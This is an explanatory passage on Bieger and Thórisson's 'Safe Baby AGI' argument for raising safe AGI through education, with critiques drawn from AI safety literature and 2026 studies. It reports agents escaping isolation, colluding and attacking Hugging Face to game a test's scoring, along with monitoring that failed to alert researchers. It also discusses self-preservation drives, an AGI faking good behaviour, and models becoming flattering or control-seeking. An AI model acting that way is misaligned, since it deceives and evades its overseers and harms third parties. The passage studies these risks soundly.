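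They divided the job in three ways, which they also presented at the 2018 AGI conference in *Task Analysis for Teaching Cumulative Learners*. The first division is by decision, such as predicting an arrival time or choosing which conflict to deal with first, and the full analysis lists sixteen decisions. The second is by feature, so that a learner can master calm weather before dealing with wind. The third is by functionality, meaning pieces of automation that would each be useful to a controller on their own.

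For early experiments, they designed a much simpler version. It has a fixed number of aircraft, each with a speed and a distance from the runway, and the system can tell an aircraft to go 10% faster or slower. The system earns 10 points for each landing and loses 1,000 if another aircraft lands within a minute.

Suppose aircraft B is 100 kilometres away and aircraft C is 104, and both are flying at 400 kilometres an hour. They will land after 15 and 15.6 minutes, which is too close together. The suggested method is to try speeding up B first. B would then land after 13.6 minutes, which creates a new conflict if aircraft A is due after 13. The system should therefore try slowing down C, which would then land after 17.3 minutes, provided that no other aircraft is due within a minute of that.

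A program could follow this method without learning anything, so the simple version is a test of teaching rather than a useful product. It also shows why lessons should start with prediction. A learner must predict arrival times to detect a conflict, and must detect a conflict before it can resolve it. In the realistic version, the learner would practise prediction without wind or rain, then with each separately, and finally with both. Bieger and Thórisson planned to test three of the nine tutoring techniques from *Raising AI*: extra rewards, simplification and decomposition.

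Extra rewards from a teacher, such as one for each conflict the system resolves, would be particularly helpful here because landings alone give much less useful feedback. An arrival takes at least half an hour, and the controller does not need to do anything for most of that time. The reward for a safe landing may therefore have nothing to do with the system's latest action, and if two aircraft land too close together, the mistake may have been a failure to act many minutes earlier.

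The system would take over the job gradually too. It would start with a few small tasks alongside a human controller, handling easy cases and handing over those it had not yet learned. This would let controllers use a partly trained system safely, but only if it could recognize difficult cases.

Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, argued that good average performance was not enough. Air traffic controllers' procedures are designed to prevent every crash, so an airport may refuse a system that outperforms people on average if it might fail unpredictably. They listed nineteen requirements, covering how the system learns, whether its learning is cumulative, how flexible it is, and whether people can understand it. For example, controllers should be able to trace its decisions and switch off individual functions. Ideally, they should also be able to tell it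 when the minimum separation between aircraft changes, and it should adapt almost at once. The technical report adds that it should learn quickly from a controller's corrections.

They then compared eight approaches to AI with these requirements by examining their designs, without running any of them. Deep neural networks failed almost every requirement, while NARS and AERA met nearly all of them. This method favours systems with ambitious designs, and Thórisson had helped build AERA. However, the technical report estimates that a graduate student would need about a year, with expert help, to prepare NARS for the project, and that getting AERA running would take at least 24 person-months.

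The assessment of neural networks is also partly out of date. Language models, which are deep networks, accept inputs of varying length and can often learn a new task from a few examples. But a large network's decisions are still hard to trace, and training it on something new can still make it worse at what it learned before.

Neither document reports a trained arrival controller, so the teaching plan remained untested. By May 2018, Bieger and Thórisson had worked out how to measure performance, learning speed and data efficiency in the simplified version of the task, but had not settled on procedures for more realistic versions. They also had no concrete way to evaluate whether people could understand the system's decisions.

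### Later work in Reykjavik

Thórisson's group continued this line of research without Bieger. Thórisson lists Leonard Eberding, Arash Sheikhlar and S. P. Andrason as his collaborators on SAGE (2020), a platform for evaluating a broad range of learners. *Elements of Task Theory* followed in 2021, with Matteo Belenchia as first author. Belenchia also wrote a master's thesis that year on a theory of tasks based on cause and effect.

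## Why did he think education was the best hope for safe AGI?

Bieger thought that nobody could prove in advance that an AGI would be safe, but that its developers would have great influence over it while it was young. He, Thórisson and Wang made this argument together in *Safe Baby AGI*, a position paper without experiments.

### What the paper was answering

Bieger and colleagues were replying to people who feared that AGI could wipe out humanity. One source of this fear was the fast takeoff, a scenario in which an AI of roughly human ability improves itself so much within seconds, hours or days that people have no time to react. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed this scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

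Another was the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to pursue certain other goals, which he called basic drives. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) list these as self-improvement, self-preservation, preserving existing goals and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. It could therefore come into conflict with people even if it had no ill will towards them.

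Some writers concluded that AGI research should slow down or stop while theorists worked on safety. Bieger and colleagues cited the survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) for this view. The survey covered proposals such as review boards that could restrict or ban dangerous projects, and a treaty that would oblige states to suspend research if experts were worried enough.

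The reply in *Safe Baby AGI* has five steps:

1. An AGI has to adapt to situations its designers did not foresee, so its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. Even someone with the full source code could not predict its behaviour far ahead, and no mathematical proof could guarantee its safety.
2. Any real AGI has limited time, energy, hardware and knowledge, so it will make mistakes. It is weakest when first switched on, because programming even a child's knowledge by hand is close to impossible.
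3. To become dangerous, it would have to gain hardware, software, knowledge or skill. Its developers could notice this and step in, since even the most extreme forecasts put more than one step between harmless and catastrophic.
4. What it later values will depend largely on its upbringing, which its developers can choose.
5. Researchers should therefore build AGI carefully in the laboratory and study how it behaves, instead of waiting for a theory.

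They explicitly set aside the danger of people misusing AGI. This is a serious gap in an argument about upbringing, because a system that adopts whatever values its teachers choose will adopt harmful ones too. Thórisson had dealt with misuse separately, by writing a software licence that forbids using a program for war, invasion of privacy or violations of human rights. He described the licence in a 2014 MIRI interview, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*.

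### Proof and prediction

The first step is too strong. A system can be unpredictable in general and still have some provable properties. For example, the simple arrival controller in Bieger's later work tells aircraft to fly 10% faster or slower. Nobody can predict which instructions it will give after months of learning, but a short program could block every instruction outside that range, and an engineer could prove that the block works.

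Bieger and his colleagues could reply that such guarantees cover the wrong things. The block does not ensure that the aircraft land safely, because that also depends on weather, pilots and other traffic. A proof of safe landing would need a description of the world, and it would fail if that description were wrong. Proving the properties people care about most in an AGI, such as never harming anyone, would also require such a description.

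The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that worked on the theory of AI safety, argued for starting with theory in its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein agreed that nobody can predict each action of a system smarter than themselves, but thought people could still reason about such a system in more abstract terms. They also argued that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come before the working system.

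Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a chess position does not determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, but programmers now knew what their practical shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of what a safe AGI should do.

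Others at the time thought this was feasible. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) wrote that researchers could already use equations to describe harmful behaviours of future systems and to propose designs that avoid them. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* points to computer security, where researchers studied covert channels (hidden ways for programs to communicate) decades before anyone saw them in real use.

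The two sides were closer than the abstract of *Safe Baby AGI* suggests. Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting work on theory early, which does not require halting other research. They also accepted that nobody could explain why a particular AGI works as intended until someone had designed one. Bieger and colleagues showed that a complete guarantee is unrealistic, but they did not show that theory is useless before there is a system to study.

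One of MIRI's own examples partly supports Bieger. Researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a warning that tests are not enough, since a system may exploit features of the real world that its designers left out of their model. But a proof based on the same model would also have missed the radio, which was discovered because someone built the device.

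Thórisson's statements do not fit well with the first step. In the interview with MIRI, he called AERA, his group's self-developing system, "seemingly predictable" and suggested that it might offer a new way to make such systems trustworthy. He compared this to knowing that your grandmother will not rob a bank, because you have known her all your life. Such confidence is based on experience, so it is compatible with the lack of a proof. However, people's confidence in their grandmothers also depends on long experience with other humans, and nobody would have comparable experience with the first AGI.

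### Weakness as a safeguard

Omohundro's argument concerns what a system would do if it reasoned well about its goals. Bieger and colleagues answered that a real AGI might never do this reasoning. It would be pursuing many goals at once, might have more useful things to think about, and might see people as valuable partners. If it considered attacking humanity, it would have to allow for its mistakes. A failed attempt could lead to its destruction, and it could not rule out that a more powerful AI was also hiding and waiting.

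The point about risk is a problem for the rest of the paper. An AGI that holds back because it might fail has not acquired good values. It would behave well while it was weak, and its developers would probably conclude that its upbringing was working. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already warned that an AGI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave correctly throughout its socialisation.

The paper answers that an AI at the level of a baby could not manage such a deception. This is plausible at the start, but the developers would also need to know when it stops being true, and the paper gives no test for that.

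### Noticing danger in time

Early monitoring protects people only if the warning signs are visible and the developers act on them. Bieger and his colleagues thought it should not be difficult to detect an AGI that was radically improving itself, collecting resources or learning harmful skills. They singled out learning to read and gaining internet access, because whichever came second would give the system vast amounts of knowledge. To avoid a fast takeoff, developers would have to prevent such gains in knowledge.

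Developers of language models did the opposite. Even the small research models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) began by processing 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, which would take a person reading day and night almost 3,000 years. A language model does start with no knowledge, as the second step says, but it cannot follow a conversation at that point. By the time anyone can teach it how to behave, it has processed more text than any human ever will. Many AI agents now work online too. This comparison is not Bieger's, as he has no known later statement about language models.

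An incident in July 2026 shows how early detection can fail. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking problems, some of them impossible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

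The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July and attacked on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

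The agents left plenty of evidence to notice, writing out their reasoning in words and posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Keeping the system in the laboratory did not provide protection either, since OpenAI described the model that mainly drove the incident as an internal prototype it had not intended to release.

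The agents' limitations did not make them safe either. They had soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they carried out the attack in large part because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. Breaking into other machines is also one of the behaviours that Sotala and Yampolskiy expected Omohundro's drives to produce.

Bieger and his colleagues could fairly answer that these agents were already past the baby stage on which the argument depends. They could read, they knew how to hack, and OpenAI had set them hacking problems. The attack also fell far short of a catastrophe, and people could still step in. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports that the company paused some training, tightened its monitoring and began teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible. That fits the third step quite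 well, though it is less reassuring that the company intervened after the attack.

Speed is another problem. Bieger and colleagues argued against a takeoff in a single step, but Sotala and Yampolskiy counted anything up to a few years as a hard takeoff, because society might need longer than that to respond. They also explained why a slow start could mislead people. If human work is the bottleneck in AI development, automating half of it would at most double the speed of progress, which may look manageable, but automating over 99% could make progress a hundred times as fast as at the beginning.

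### Whether teaching instils the intended values

Bieger and colleagues suggested teaching an AGI peaceful ways to reach its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships, and guiding it through stages of moral development. They thought the AGI would be unlikely to consider using skills that it lacked and that nobody had trained it to use.

The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that humans are not blank slates, and that a mind's design affects which values it can adopt. Societies have long tried to instil chosen values in people and still have no reliable method. They reinforce those values with rewards and punishments, which might have no effect on a very powerful AGI.

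A learner may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Soares and Fallenstein imagined training a system on many scenes of happy people, labelled good, and of suffering people, labelled bad. The simplest rule that fits these examples may be that human-shaped things should look happy, so the system might build smiling mechanical dolls. Making the system more intelligent would not necessarily help, because it might work out what its teachers meant without adopting it as a goal, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

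Researchers can now test some of this on language models. Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI, then asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a harmful action in thousands of imagined situations. The added text about AI included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up only about 1% of the training text. The table shows the share of harmful choices.

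| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the added accounts | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

This is the best evidence here for the fourth step, because the good examples also affected the model's choices in situations that the added accounts had not covered. The benefit lasted after all the models had gone through the same later training in how to behave as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

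Other results from the same study fit the idea of childhood less well. The researchers got most of the benefit even when they added the good examples only in the last tenth of this first phase of training, so the earliest lessons were not especially important. After the later training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The study also used multiple-choice questions, which don't show what a model would do during days of work with real tools. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

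Teaching an AI one value can change others in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values. The training consistently instilled the intended value but also shifted others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible 0.89 for this kind of method. A teacher who chose lessons by their apparent subject would therefore often fail to foresee their side effects.

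Even good lessons can have unwelcome side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found that training on positive values made models safer, but every value they tried also made the models more flattering. Narrow lessons can also have much wider effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to write insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy in other situations. Researchers still disagree about why.

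So upbringing does shape what a machine goes on to do, as Bieger and his colleagues expected, but they were too confident that developers could steer the result, at least with current methods. Their best reply is that these are problems for a science of teaching to solve, and Bieger later wanted a theory of artificial pedagogy that would predict the effects of a lesson.

### Building or waiting

The fifth step has held up in one respect. Bieger and colleagues predicted that working designs would help research on safety as well as on capability. What researchers learned from the experiments and the incident described above came from systems in operation, and it is hard to see how they could have learned it from theory alone.

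But the same work also makes AI more powerful, and may do so faster than it makes AI safe. Soares and Fallenstein therefore concentrated on research that would help with safety in particular. Bieger and his colleagues compared AGI with nuclear energy and genetic engineering, which call for caution, but did not say who should decide when a project had gone too far. They wrote that developers should let an AGI develop only as far as they are "comfortable with", which leaves the decision to the people with the most to gain from continuing.

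Steunebrink, who later worked with Bieger on the pedagogical pentagon, had a somewhat firmer procedure in mind. According to Davey (2016) in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, he wanted to test what an agent had understood after each stage of teaching. Depending on the result, researchers would continue, repeat the stage or start over. Davey notes that this approach requires a lot of in-person work with the machine, and Steunebrink said the teaching and testing methods still needed much development.

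Careful work in one laboratory also doesn't protect the world from an unsafe AGI built in another. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that any solution has to make nearly all AGIs safe, or stop the unsafe ones from doing much harm. *Safe Baby AGI* offers no solution to this, but a ban on research has a similar problem. Thórisson told MIRI that a ban would work only if it applied everywhere, and that compliance would be hard to ensure. He preferred to let scientists choose their questions, subject to general safety measures, and to regulate applications through permits and inspections. Sotala and Yampolskiy also considered regulation promising, though unlikely in the near future, so the practical disagreement was partly about whether it should cover research as well as use.

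The paper seems to have had little influence on this debate. Everitt and colleagues' 2018 review of the AGI safety literature does not cite it, although one review is limited evidence. The idea of raising an AI has since reappeared independently. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) also compares training an AI to bringing up a child, and does not cite Bieger.

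Aydin and colleagues designed their version for language models, which start reading before anyone can teach them. They would therefore put the upbringing into the training text. They would rewrite it as the experiences of a single "I", arrange it from simple to complex, and include values from the first token. An existing model could act as the teacher by doing the rewriting. *Safe Baby AGI* relied on the learner being too weak to do harm while its teachers worked on its values. Aydin and colleagues hope instead that nobody could later remove the values and keep the skills, but they have not tested this.
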